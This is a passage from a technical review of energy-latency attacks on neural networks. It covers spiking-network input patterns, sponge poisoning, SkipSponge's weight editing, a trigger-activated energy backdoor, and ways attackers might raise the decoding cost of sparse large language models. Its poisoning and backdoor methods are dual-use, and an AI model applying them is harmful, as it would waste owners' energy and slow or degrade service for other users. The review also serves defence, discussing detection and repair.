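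The paper suggests, but does not test, that an attacker could apply the pattern through compromised sensor software, stuck pixels, a fixed light in the camera's view or a steady sound near a microphone. The software route looks the most plausible, because the pattern specifies the exact time step of each flip and some flips delete events. A lamp would have to flicker in sync with the start of every recording, and it could not delete chosen events.

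### What the attacks would do to a battery

Raptis and Stratigopoulos converted SynOps into energy at 23.6 picojoules each.

| Dataset | Ordinary input | Extra, per-input attack | Extra, fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 3.40 mJ | 1.66 mJ | 0.644 mJ |
| SHD | 0.059 mJ | 0.034 mJ | 0.014 mJ |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 8.98 mJ | 13.24 mJ | 0.808 mJ |

The fixed pattern adds 808 microjoules to each gesture. At one inference per second, that is about 70 joules a day (0.000808 × 86,400 = 69.8), or 25.5 kilojoules a year. Each recording lasts 1.45 seconds, so this rate requires overlapping recordings. If the recordings ran one after another, the total would be about 48 joules a day.

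Seventy joules a day is an average of 0.8 milliwatts. Davies and colleagues give 70 milliwatts as the low end for useful networks on IBM's TrueNorth, another neuromorphic chip. On a device that draws that much, the fixed pattern would shorten battery life by about 1%. The per-input attack, at 13 milliwatts, would matter far more if an attacker could run it fast enough.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos acknowledge that the energy figures leave out static power and the updates of the membrane potentials, and they name measurements on a Loihi chip as future work. The omission exaggerates the relative increase in energy. If half of a chip's ordinary energy went on things other than SynOps, raising SynOps by a factor of 2.6 would raise total energy by a factor of 1.8, and the fixed pattern's 9% would shrink to 4.5%. The measurements on a robot's network showed a nearly linear relationship between energy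 and activity, but such a relationship is compatible with a large fixed amount of energy use.

The attacks could also slow the network down. Raptis and Stratigopoulos count the delay in time steps, which works when each step has a fixed length, commonly one millisecond on Loihi. But Loihi can also run each step as fast as its traffic allows, and then more spikes can make the steps longer.

### Does a conventional network cost the same for every input?

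In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos say this weakness has no clean equivalent in conventional networks, because the number of multiply-accumulates between input and output is "essentially input-independent". This is true on hardware that carries out every multiplication, such as an ordinary graphics card, but not on hardware that skips zeros, as Krithivasan and colleagues showed with their attacks on the simulated Cnvlutin chip. Raptis and Stratigopoulos mention such hardware in their review of earlier attacks.

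The energy savings of spiking networks also depend on the hardware. A graphics card that simulates a spiking network by multiplying full grids of numbers does the same work whether or not the neurons fire. But developers choose spiking networks in order to run them on event-driven chips, while most conventional networks run on hardware that doesn't skip scattered zeros.

Activity can also have more room to increase in spiking networks. A neuron that normally fires in 5% of time steps could in theory fire 20 times as often, whereas an image classifier with a density of 0.5 can at most double its number of non-zero activations. The paper reports increases of up to 2.46 times in spikes, but not the firing rates that would show how much further activity could have risen. Its experiments do not show that an attacker can push activity "arbitrarily close" to every neuron firing all the time, as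 the paper claims.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also believe theirs is the first fixed pattern to increase the work in the main calculation of any type of network. Flat images are a close precedent because they produce dense activations in many image classifiers, but they replace the original picture, while a fixed pattern leaves it largely intact. Researchers attacking object detectors tried to use a fixed pattern to increase the work in the main calculation of YOLO, a widely used detector, but failed. Detectors have few zeros to remove, so that failure is weak evidence about image classifiers.

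### Lowering the firing threshold

In 2024, Yang and colleagues presented EOS, which changes the network's firing thresholds rather than its input. As Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe it, EOS uses Row-Hammer, a technique that accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Flipping a few well-chosen bits lowers the thresholds, so the neurons fire more readily.

In the example neuron, three widely spaced spikes never pushed the potential above 1. With a threshold of 0.6, the same three spikes would make the neuron fire three times. To lower the threshold, the attacker must disturb the device's memory, which is harder than controlling an input, but the change then affects everything the network processes.

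## Removing zeros by tampering with the model

An attacker who controls a network's training, or who can edit its weights afterwards, can make the model produce few zeros on every input. Ordinary users' photographs then take more time and energy to process, so the attacker does not need crafted inputs.

### Who could poison the training

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) introduced this attack in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*. They mainly consider a customer who pays another company to train a network. The customer supplies the training images, sets a minimum accuracy, and tests the finished network on images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer can pass this test because a network can classify well even with few zeros.

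The attacker could also be a participant in federated learning, in which many users train a shared model and each contributes some of the updates to its weights. To represent such an attacker, Cinà and colleagues tampered with only 5% or 15% of the training updates.

### A reward for non-zero activations

Training normally adjusts the weights w to minimise a loss L, which measures the network's errors. Sponge poisoning subtracts a second term:

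Σ L(x, y, w) − λ · Σ E(x, w)

The first sum covers all training images x with their labels y. The second covers only the images that the attacker controls. E estimates the number of non-zero activations, and λ sets how much they matter compared with errors. The estimate adds up a smooth curve over all activations a:

E(x, w) = Σ a² / (a² + σ)

With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0.001 counts as 0.01, an activation of 0.01 counts as 0.5, and an activation of 0.1 counts as 0.99. A much larger σ makes the count inaccurate, while a much smaller one makes the curve too steep for gradient descent.

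Cinà and colleagues also tried rewarding the size of the activations, as Shumailov and colleagues had done in their L-BFGS search for sponge images. This mostly failed to raise energy use. In the worst case, the accuracy of VGG16 on photographs of faces fell from 77% to 19%, and its energy use fell by about a quarter. Rewarding large activations also conflicts with weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps weights small. Rewarding the number of non-zero activations avoids this conflict because even tiny activations count.

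Raising the attacker's share of updates from 5% to 15% changed the rise in energy by less than two percentage points, probably because ordinary updates do little to restore the zeros, since their loss depends on the network's answers. All images also pass through the same weights, so a change learned on a few images affects the rest. However, the experiments altered a share of the updates within a single training run and did not simulate separate federated participants.

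### How much of the saving disappears

Cinà and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They sorted the faces into eight classes by makeup, smile and open mouth. They estimated energy with the simulator that Shumailov and colleagues built. The energy ratio in the table is again energy with zero-skipping divided by energy without it, so a ratio of 1 means no saving. The attacker controlled 5% of the updates.

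| Dataset | Network | Energy ratio | Rise in energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.749 → 0.915 | 22% | 92.3% → 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.689 → 0.889 | 29% | 88.0% → 87.6% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.767 → 0.955 | 25% | 94.7% → 94.0% |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 0.708 → 0.948 | 34% | 93.3% → 90.9% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.673 → 0.975 | 45% | 76.2% → 78.7% |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 0.627 → 0.978 | 56% | 77.1% → 79.6% |

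For VGG16 on CelebA, the largest possible rise is 59% (1 / 0.627 = 1.59), so the attack removed nearly all of the saving. Crafted images remove much less of it because they have to work with fixed weights, while poisoning can change the weights and thresholds. For the two mirror-image edge detectors described earlier, lowering both thresholds from +0.1 to −0.6 would let outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 both pass through ReLU. No image could make both detectors pass with the original thresholds.

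Most of the lost zeros came from ReLU and from max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small area. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the share of non-zero values rose from about 50% to 90% in the first ReLU's output, but by only about 10 percentage points in the last one's. On CelebA, all the ReLU layers lost many zeros. Cinà and colleagues suggest that larger images may make the attack more effective.

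Accuracy rose on CelebA. The researchers suggest that a network with more active neurons can work with smaller weights and so form smoother boundaries between classes, but they did not test this.

te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, reran the published code and got almost the same result for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a 22.6% rise in energy for one point of accuracy. VGG16 did worse in their hands. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 74% on traffic signs, a loss that a customer's accuracy check should catch.

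### A test on two phone chips

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran poisoned networks on phones with two Qualcomm chips, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and the older Snapdragon 845. Their app classified CIFAR-10 images continuously for about half an hour, with the phone in flight mode and the screen at its dimmest. The table shows their readings for MobileNetV3 on the newer chip. The last column is power multiplied by time. The power and time figures exclude the first ten rounds, before the phone had heated up.

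| Strength of attack (λ) | Battery used | Average power | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 6.32 W | 2,229 s | 14.1 kJ |
| 1 | 17% | 6.98 W | 2,027 s | 14.1 kJ |
| 10 | 20% | 6.98 W | 1,933 s | 13.5 kJ |
| 20 | 21% | 7.08 W | 2,033 s | 14.4 kJ |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack works on modern phone chips, but only their battery readings support this. Power rose by up to 12%, but the poisoned networks finished sooner, so the calculated energy rose by at most 2%. With MobileNetV2, battery use on the newer chip rose from 16% to 20%, while the measured power fell slightly. On the older chip, the effects were too small for a firm conclusion.

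Heat may explain some of the disagreement, because phones slow down when they get hot. The researchers also acknowledge that Android's software readings are imprecise. They attribute the stronger effect on the newer chip to its AI accelerator, but their example of a phone chip that skips zeros is Samsung's Exynos 9820. The test is therefore weak evidence that a loss of zeros drained the battery.

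### SkipSponge edits a finished model

te Lintelo and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their attacker has the weights of a finished network and a few sample images, and could be an employee or someone who downloads a popular model, edits it and uploads it again. The attack, SkipSponge, changes only biases, including the shift β in batch normalisation:

1. Run the sample images through the network and record the values that each bias contributes to, just before ReLU.
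2. Start with the first layer and pick the bias whose values are the most negative on average, since it causes the most zeros.
3. Raise that bias by half the standard deviation of its values.
4. Measure accuracy and energy. If total accuracy has fallen by more than the attacker allows, or energy has gone down, undo the step and move to the next bias. Otherwise raise the same bias again.

In the earlier example of a textured image, batch normalisation produced the values 1.20, −0.40, 0.80, −0.80, 0.30 and 0.10, and ReLU kept the four positive ones. Raising the bias by 0.5 makes five of the six values positive, and raising it by another 0.5 makes them all positive.

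When allowed to lower accuracy by up to five points, SkipSponge raised the energy ratio of image classifiers by 1.4 to 11.8%, with the largest increase for VGG16 on handwritten digits. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 used 3.0% more energy and lost five points of accuracy, a much worse trade-off than with sponge poisoning.

SkipSponge raised the energy ratio more than sponge poisoning did on networks that produce images. The increases were 13.1% and 4.4% on an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs pictures, and about 5% and 1.5% on StarGAN, which alters faces in photographs. In a user study, 47 participants judged SkipSponge's faces closer than sponge poisoning's to those of the untampered network in 87% of their answers.

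The attack needs little data. With five CIFAR-10 images, it raised the energy ratio of VGG16 by 3.3% and reduced accuracy from 91% to 88%. With 500 images, it raised the ratio by 4.0% and reduced accuracy to 89%.

### A backdoor that waits for a trigger

Both of these attacks raise the cost of every input, so the owner may notice it. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to lose zeros only when an image contains a trigger, in this case a faint brightness gradient. They added it to less than 5% of the training images and trained in two phases:

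1. They put all images with the trigger into an extra class, so that the network learned to tell them apart. The loss rewarded non-zero activations on these images and penalised them on clean ones.
2. They deleted the extra class, restored the true labels and continued training with the same rewards and penalties.

The table shows density after ReLU, followed by accuracy in brackets.

| Network and dataset | Untampered | Backdoor, clean image | Backdoor, trigger |
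|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.588 (94.5%) | 0.578 (94.4%) | 0.610 (92.6%) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.592 (72.9%) | 0.622 (68.0%) | 0.660 (66.1%) |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.646 (94.4%) | 0.655 (93.2%) | 0.676 (92.0%) |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 0.628 (72.7%) | 0.657 (69.4%) | 0.675 (60.7%) |

The backdoor was well hidden only in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The other three networks were denser on clean images too, and those trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, lost several points of accuracy. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suspect that these networks are too small to learn opposite behaviours while solving a difficult task.

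Processing an image with the trigger took only 1.1 to 1.4% more simulated energy than processing a clean image in the same network. The researchers did not report how the gradient affects an untampered network, so part of this difference may come from the gradient itself rather than the tampering.

### Tampering compared with crafted inputs

Some of the same researchers compared several attacks on these networks in *Energy-Latency Attacks*. The table converts their average energy figures into changes relative to the untampered network's energy use on clean images.

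| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | +2.2% | +3.1% | −1.3% | +0.5% |
| Sparsity attack | +0.2% | +0.1% | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| Sponge poisoning | +0.6% | +0.9% | +1.0% | +2.4% |
| Backdoor with trigger | +0.8% | +2.5% | +2.1% | +3.1% |

Sponge poisoning can probably do more harm than the small effect in these figures suggests. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, zero-skipping saved only 13% of the energy in this comparison, against 25% in the original experiments, so there was less saving for the attack to remove. The poisoning also raised density after ReLU only slightly, from 0.588 to 0.604, and the rerun by te Lintelo and colleagues shows that stronger poisoning is possible with little loss of accuracy. The sparsity attack was also much weaker here than Krithivasan and colleagues had reported,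 which suggests that the results depend heavily on the settings.

Tampering requires access to the training process or the weights, which most attackers lack, whereas anyone who can submit a picture can send a flat image. But a poisoner needs to act only once. If crafted images make up 1% of a service's traffic and each uses 50% more energy, total use rises by 0.5%, and the rise ends when the attacker stops. A poisoned model that uses 50% more energy on every image raises total use by 50% until the owner replaces it.

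The owner can check a model for tampering before deployment by measuring its density on ordinary images, whereas crafted inputs arrive only after deployment. Strong poisoning is easy to notice, since te Lintelo and colleagues found that in VGG16 on CIFAR-10 it raised the share of positive activations in every layer by 10 to 50%, and to more than 99% in some layers. SkipSponge left the share unchanged in some layers and raised it by only a few points in others.

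Detecting a smaller change requires a baseline. The untampered networks in Cinà and colleagues' experiments had energy ratios between 0.627 and 0.767, so a customer who has never trained the network cannot easily tell what is normal. Even if the customer sets a maximum ratio, the attacker can stay below it by choosing a smaller λ. A test on clean images would also miss a well-hidden backdoor. But the attacks hardest to detect this way also did the least damage in these experiments.

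### Repairing a poisoned model

Cinà and colleagues tried to repair their most heavily poisoned networks by training them for another 100 epochs (passes through the training images) with the sign of λ reversed, which penalized non-zero activations. Developers can use the same penalty on an unpoisoned network to save energy.

| Dataset | Network | Untampered ratio | Poisoned ratio | Repaired ratio | Accuracy, poisoned → repaired |
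|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 90.9% → 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 87.9% → 85.5% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 92.9% → 92.7% |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 93.2% → 90.3% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 78.1% → 78.0% |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 79.7% → 78.7% |

On CelebA, the repaired networks used less energy than the untampered ones. On traffic signs, VGG16 recovered less than a fifth of the lost saving and became less accurate.

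The original training also took 100 epochs, so repairing a model takes as much training as making a new one. Shorter repairs left the networks with higher energy use or lower accuracy than untampered ones. Cinà and colleagues therefore consider repair too expensive for a customer who outsourced the training for lack of computing power, and advise throwing the model away. But the customer would then have to pay for a replacement, unless an untampered copy exists.

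te Lintelo and colleagues tested cheaper repairs, including retraining for 5% of the original epochs and adding random noise to the weights. They found that standard methods did not work against SkipSponge. Versions that specifically lowered the biases worked better, but ruined the performance of some networks.

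## Skipping inactive neurons in large language models

The attacks so far mostly concern hardware that skips individual zeros. Language models usually run on graphics cards, which gain little from skipping scattered zeros. But when a model writes an answer for one user, the card spends most of its time fetching weights, and each inactive neuron lets it skip thousands of them.

### Why writing one token at a time is slow

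A language model first processes all the tokens of the prompt together, a stage called prefill. In the next stage, called decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the card must read nearly all the weights from its memory again.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights of two bytes each, so generating each token requires reading about 16 gigabytes. *RoShift* (Song, Seo et al., 2026) measured 100.6 tokens per second for this model on an RTX 5090 graphics card, which means the card read roughly 1.6 terabytes of weights per second. The card does only one multiply-accumulate with each weight it reads, so its multipliers are idle most of the time. Memory speed is therefore often the bottleneck when a model serves one user.

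As on the EIE chip, a zero activation lets the program skip a whole column of weights. If the program stores each column's weights next to each other in memory, the card can jump from one useful column to the next and still read efficiently. When a certain output is known to be unnecessary, the program can also skip the row that produces it.

### One feed-forward layer, step by step

Most current language models have gated feed-forward layers, which process a token's activations x in four steps:

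1. Gate: g = φ(W_gate x), where φ is the activation function.
2. Up: u = W_up x.
3. Multiply: h = g × u, neuron by neuron.
4. Down: y = W_down h.

Each neuron has one row in W_gate, one row in W_up and one column in W_down. In ProSparse-LLaMA2-7B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that uses ReLU, x has 4,096 values and each layer has 11,008 neurons. Each neuron therefore has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, and each layer has about 135 million.

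Suppose three neurons have gate totals of −1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. After ReLU, their gate values are 0, 0.8 and 0.1. The first neuron contributes nothing, whatever its up value, so the program can skip its row in W_up and its column in W_down. If the other two have up values of 2 and 5, they pass 1.6 and 0.5 to the last step.

The program has to calculate every gate value to identify the zeros. If 90% of the gate values are zero, it still has to read all of W_gate and a tenth of each of the other two grids, which is 40% of the layer's weights. If it could identify the inactive neurons in advance, it would need to read only 10%.

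### Predicting which neurons will be active

Deja Vu, a 2023 method, trains a small network for each layer to predict which neurons will be active. It runs this network while the graphics card is computing the attention layer, so most of the network's running time adds no delay. PowerInfer, from 2024, also uses trained predictors. It stores the most frequently active neurons in the graphics card's memory and computes the others on the computer's main processor.

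Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues (2026), in *SVDP*, build a predictor without training. They approximate W_gate by the product of two much thinner grids, A and B, using singular value decomposition, a standard method for compressing a grid of numbers. For the layer above, A and B together have 3.9 million weights, compared with 45 million in W_gate. The program then works as follows:

1. Calculate ABx + b, where b holds an adjustable offset for each neuron, and treat neurons with a positive result as active.
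2. Calculate the exact gate values of these neurons, and drop any that turn out to be zero.
3. Calculate the up and down steps for the remaining neurons.

If the predictor marks an inactive neuron as active, the program reads its weights unnecessarily but the answer stays the same. If it misses an active neuron, the answer can change. The offsets control this trade-off. Serbin and colleagues set them using about 10,000 tokens of sample text, starting with the neurons whose omission would change the layer's output least.

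With d inputs, D neurons and thin grids of width r, the number of multiplications is

r(d + D) + (1 − s)dD + 2(1 − s′)dD

where s is the share of neurons that the predictor rules out and s′ is the share ruled out after the exact check. With r = 256, s = 0.5 and s′ = 0.9, the three terms are 3.9, 22.5 and 9.0 million. The total of 35.4 million is 3.8 times smaller than for the full layer.

On an RTX 3090 graphics card, however, the model ran only 1.64 times as fast. The method doesn't speed up attention, and the measured time includes prefill, where the method skips nothing. Reading scattered rows is also less efficient than reading a whole grid. At 95% sparsity, a feed-forward layer needed a twentieth of the multiplications but ran only 4.67 times as fast, even without counting the predictor's time.

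Serbin and colleagues also tested several predictors on this model in the same software. Polar Sparsity is a 2025 method designed for serving many users at once.

| Predictor | Average over eight benchmarks | Code generation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 17.7% | 1.00× |
| Deja Vu | 33.4% | 2.4% | 1.64× |
| Polar Sparsity | 35.5% | 6.1% | 1.64× |
| PowerInfer | 37.9% | 15.9% | 1.63× |
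| SVDP | 38.8% | 17.7% | 1.64× |

The researchers trained the Deja Vu and Polar Sparsity predictors themselves and ran every predictor in sequence with the attention layer, so the table compares predictors rather than complete systems. Accuracy on short science questions hardly changed with any of the four predictors. Accuracy on code fell much more, probably because one wrong token can break a program.

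SVDP works best in models with ReLU. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which uses SiLU, ruling out only 25% of the neurons reduced the code score from 61% to 49%.

### Thresholds and top-k

Models with SiLU or GELU need a rule that sets small activations to zero. TEAL, first published in 2024, uses a fixed threshold for each grid of weights. It runs sample text through the model and chooses each threshold so that the desired share of activations falls below it on average. WINA, from 2025, uses top-k, which keeps the same number of activations for every token. It ranks activations by size multiplied by the length (norm) of their weight column, because a small activation with large weights can matter more than a larger one with small weights.

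The table compares a threshold of 0.2 with a plain top-4 rule on two example tokens, each with eight activations. The loss is the share of the activations' summed squares that each rule removes.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the activations | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Kept by the threshold | 2 | 6 |
| Loss with the threshold | 1.8% | 1.0% |
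| Kept by top-4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss with top-4 | 0.5% | 19% |

Both rules keep half of the 16 activations. With the threshold, token B takes three times as much work as token A, but the loss is small for both. With top-4, both take the same work, but token B loses much more.

Agarwalla and Lin (2026), in *TopK-Guided*, measured how closely WINA and TEAL meet a target of 50% zeros in Llama-2-7B. WINA met it exactly. TEAL produced between 47.6% and 48.4% zeros, depending on the dataset, so the model read up to 5% more weights than planned. These figures are averages over 500 text samples, so single tokens may have been much further from the target.

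Their own method combines the two rules. For each token, it calculates the share of activations that fall below a TEAL-style threshold, then limits that share to within one percentage point of the target. It then skips that share of the activations and keeps the top-ranked ones. With 4,096 activations and a target of 50%, it always keeps between 2,007 and 2,088.

This guarantees a saving at most one percentage point below the promised one, though Agarwalla and Lin write that it guarantees the promised saving itself. The actual share of zeros was 49.4 to 49.5%.

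TopK-Guided also removes fewer activations in the early parts of the model, where removing them does more damage. This helps more than the flexible k. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. With a target of 70% in Llama-2-7B, WINA had a perplexity of 10.72. Removing fewer activations in the early parts alone reduced it to 10.25, the flexible k alone to 10.66, and both together to 10.15.

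*ActTail* (Hou, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses top-k with a different k for each grid of weights and needs no sample text. It calculates how strongly each grid concentrates its effect in a few directions, and keeps more activations where the concentration is stronger. With 80% of activations set to zero, LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 28.4, compared with 36.4 when every grid had the same share of zeros. Both versions are much worse than the full model, which has a perplexity of 5.1.

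### Moving activations closer to zero

A SiLU neuron's typical value often differs from zero. In the example at the start, SiLU turned neuron B's total of −2 into −0.238. If a neuron's gate value is usually close to −0.238, replacing it with zero causes nearly the same error most of the time.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract each neuron's median gate value, m, and remove what is then close to zero. To keep the result correct, they add back a separate term:

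y = W_down((g − m) × u) + Cx

The grid C combines W_up, the medians and W_down. It is the same for every input, so the program can calculate it in advance. In a model with 4,096 inputs per layer, C has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about an eighth as many as the feed-forward layer in the earlier example.

RoShift also rotates the activations, mixing them in a fixed way so that fewer of them carry most of the information. On Llama-3.1-8B with 50% zeros, average accuracy was 53.0% without either step, 54.3% with the rotation alone, 59.0% with the shift alone and 60.4% with both. The full model reached 63.9%.

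### Restoring a constant signal

In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of accuracy at high sparsity to instability inside the model. As more activations become zero, the sets of neurons activated by different inputs overlap less. They argue that later layers then lose signals that were previously present for every input.

Their remedy, Spontaneous Neurons, adds a constant list of activations α to the ones that survive the threshold:

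y = W(S(x) + α)

Here S(x) is x with its small values removed. Training adjusts only α, to make the sparse model's predictions match the full model's as closely as possible. Because Wα is the same for every input, the program can store it as a bias, which adds no measurable time.

With 50% of activations set to zero, this reduced Llama3-8B's perplexity from 8.34 to 7.83, compared with 6.75 for the full model. With 60%, perplexity fell from 11.62 to 9.63. The baseline in both cases is a harsher version of TEAL than the original, because it also removes activations from the first tokens of a text.

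A constant can correct the average error but not the part that changes from token to token. In Llama3-8B, adding the constant reduced the average distance between the sparse model's internal activations and the full model's by only about 6%. The method therefore improves accuracy but leaves the sparse model much less stable than the full one.

### Measured speed-ups and counted operations

Some of these papers measure run time, while others only count the multiplications they avoid. The table keeps the two apart.

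| Method | Model | Zeros | Measured speed-up | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVDP | ProSparse-LLaMA2-7B | About 90%, feed-forward layers only | 1.64× (RTX 3090) | Accuracy 38.9% → 38.8% |
| RoShift | Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 1.59× (RTX 5090) | Accuracy 63.9% → 60.4% |
| TEAL | Llama3-8B | 50% | 1.51× (A6000) | Perplexity 6.75 → 8.34 |
| Spontaneous Neurons | Llama3-8B | 50% | 1.50× (A6000) | Perplexity 6.75 → 7.83 |
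| ActTail | LLaMA2-7B | 70% | None, operations only | Perplexity 5.11 → 8.09 |
| TopK-Guided | Llama-2-7B | 70% | None, operations only | Perplexity 10.15, against 6.89 at 30% zeros |

RoShift's measured speedups were smaller than the expected reduction in work would suggest. Removing half of the activations should halve the work in the affected grids, and across five models it made decoding 1.51 to 1.72 times as fast on the RTX 5090. Removing 75% should reduce the work to a quarter, and it made decoding 2.23 to 2.60 times as fast. These figures include a further saving in the final layer, which chooses the next token. However, with 50% zeros, Llama-3.1-8B's peak memory use rose by 29%.

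Song and colleagues emphasise the accuracy of one version of the model but measured speed-ups on another. The first version, which loses an average of 1.6 points of accuracy at 50% zeros, removes more activations in some layers than in others. The second removes the same share of activations in every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy falls by 2.4 points in the first version and by 3.5 in the second.

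ActTail loses more accuracy than its reported averages suggest. For LLaMA2-7B with 70% zeros, Hou and colleagues report an average accuracy of 58.1% over six benchmarks, but the six scores in the same table average 49.6%. At 80% zeros, the scores average 41.1% instead of the reported 49.3%. ActTail still does better than equal shares, by 2.4 points at 70% and 3.4 points at 80%.

An average score can also hide the loss of one ability. With TopK-Guided, Llama-3-8B's average over eight benchmarks fell from 74% at 30% zeros to 70% at 50% zeros and 58% at 70% zeros. At the same three levels, the share of school maths problems it solved fell from 48% to 31% and then to 4%.

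### Several users at once

All these speed-ups are for one user at a time. When a company processes many users' tokens in a batch, the card can skip a neuron only if no token in the batch needs it.

If each of n tokens uses a share p of the neurons, independently of the others, the batch as a whole needs a share of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10%, 8 tokens together need 57% of the neurons and 32 tokens need 97%. With p = 50%, as in the experiments with TEAL, 8 tokens need 99.6%.

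Real tokens share more active neurons than independent tokens would, because some neurons are active far more often than others. Suppose that a tenth of the neurons are active for 55% of tokens and the rest for 5%. The average is still 10%, but 8 tokens together now need 40% of the neurons, and 32 tokens need 83%. Tokens from similar texts may overlap even more. But the falling overlap that Xu and colleagues describe would bring very sparse models closer to the independent case. Serbin and colleagues cite evidence that activity is very uneven and that batching still reduces sparsity, but they give no figures for the overlap.

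Batching greatly reduces the weights read per token, even when no neurons are skipped. A batch of 32 tokens that needs 97% of the neurons reads an average of 3% of the neurons' weights per token, while a single user with 10% active neurons reads 10%. Large services therefore have less reason to skip neurons than the owner of a phone or laptop.

One user's dense input can slow down everyone else in the batch, because they all wait for the same weights to be read. The table shows the share of neurons the batch needs when one token is denser than the rest, assuming that each ordinary token uses 10% of the neurons, independently of the others.

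| Tokens in the batch | All ordinary | One uses 50% | One uses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 55% | 100% |
| 8 | 57% | 76% | 100% |
| 32 | 97% | 98% | 100% |

In a batch of 8, one token that uses half of the neurons increases the weights that must be read for the whole batch by a third. In a batch of 32, the increase is under 2%. The risk to other users is therefore greatest in small shared batches, where skipping still saves a lot.

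### How an attacker could raise the cost

The experiments with these methods used ordinary text. The rest of this section is reasoning from how the methods work, not evidence from attacks on language models.

With ReLU or a threshold, the amount of computation depends on the input. An attacker who has the model's weights could count the active neurons for any text, and one who doesn't could measure the time between tokens. As with chips that skip zeros, the possible slowdown is roughly the speed-up on ordinary text, which would be about 1.5 times for TEAL on Llama3-8B and 1.6 to 1.9 times for the three models that Serbin and colleagues tested. Attacks that make a model write longer answers have increased computation far more.

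The slowdown could exceed this limit if the software that skips neurons is slower than ordinary software when there are few zeros. On a Huawei Ascend chip, feed-forward layers with 20% zeros ran at about 0.8 times the speed of the ordinary software. On the RTX 3090, they ran at 1.3 times its speed. Skipping a fifth of the work can make the layers at most 1.25 times as fast, so part of that gain probably comes from more efficient code, and no input can remove that part.

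SVDP, TopK-Guided and ActTail skip neurons only during decoding, so a prompt full of dense tokens would not be enough to attack them. The attacker would have to make the model write dense tokens. In the model that Cetin and colleagues studied, "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among the tokens that activated the most neurons. Asking the target model to write a long list of such words would look harmless, and it might work if the same words are dense in that model.

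A predictor adds a second weakness because it can miss active neurons on unfamiliar text. When Serbin and colleagues calibrated SVDP only on Chinese exam questions, its average score on seven mostly English benchmarks fell from 39.8% to 39.1%. This loss is small, but the test did not use text chosen to mislead the predictor.

### Fixed k and the risk to accuracy

With top-k, every token keeps the same number of activations, so a single user cannot increase the computation in the affected grids. An attacker would instead try to reduce accuracy with inputs like token B in the example, whose activations are all of similar size, so that top-k has to remove important ones. Attackers would usually only spoil their own answers this way, but the attack could do more harm if they planted the text in a document that someone else asks a model to summarise or translate.

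TopK-Guided is almost as strict as a fixed k in limiting how much the work varies between tokens. With a target of 50%, density can vary only between 49% and 51%, so the densest token needs about 4% more work than the sparsest. But the extra percentage point adds only about 40 of the 4,096 activations for a difficult token, so the risk to accuracy is nearly the same as with a fixed k.

A fixed k also doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of computation per batch, because tokens can keep different neurons. In a batch of 8 tokens that each keep 10% of the neurons, seven tokens together need 52%. The eighth usually raises the total to 57%, but an attacker's token would raise it to 62% if it used only neurons that the others don't need.

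Other parts of a program may still depend on the input. RoShift uses top-k but has two such shortcuts:

- It combines two correction steps into one if the overall size of a token's activations is within 5% of a value prepared in advance. Otherwise, it carries out both steps separately.
- In the final layer, it stops evaluating unlikely next tokens early. If many next tokens were almost equally likely, it could probably rule out fewer of them.

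An input could disable the first shortcut by producing activations of unusual size. In a model with the dimensions of Mistral-7B, the extra step would read 16.8 million weights per layer on top of about 126 million with 50% zeros. This would increase the number of weights read in those layers by about 13%, but the delay could be smaller because RoShift runs the corrections in parallel with the feed-forward layer.

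### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides a feed-forward layer into several smaller networks, called experts. A small network called a router chooses a fixed number of experts for each token. This is top-k applied to whole groups of neurons, so every token requires the same number of multiplications, and an attacker can only influence which experts the router chooses.

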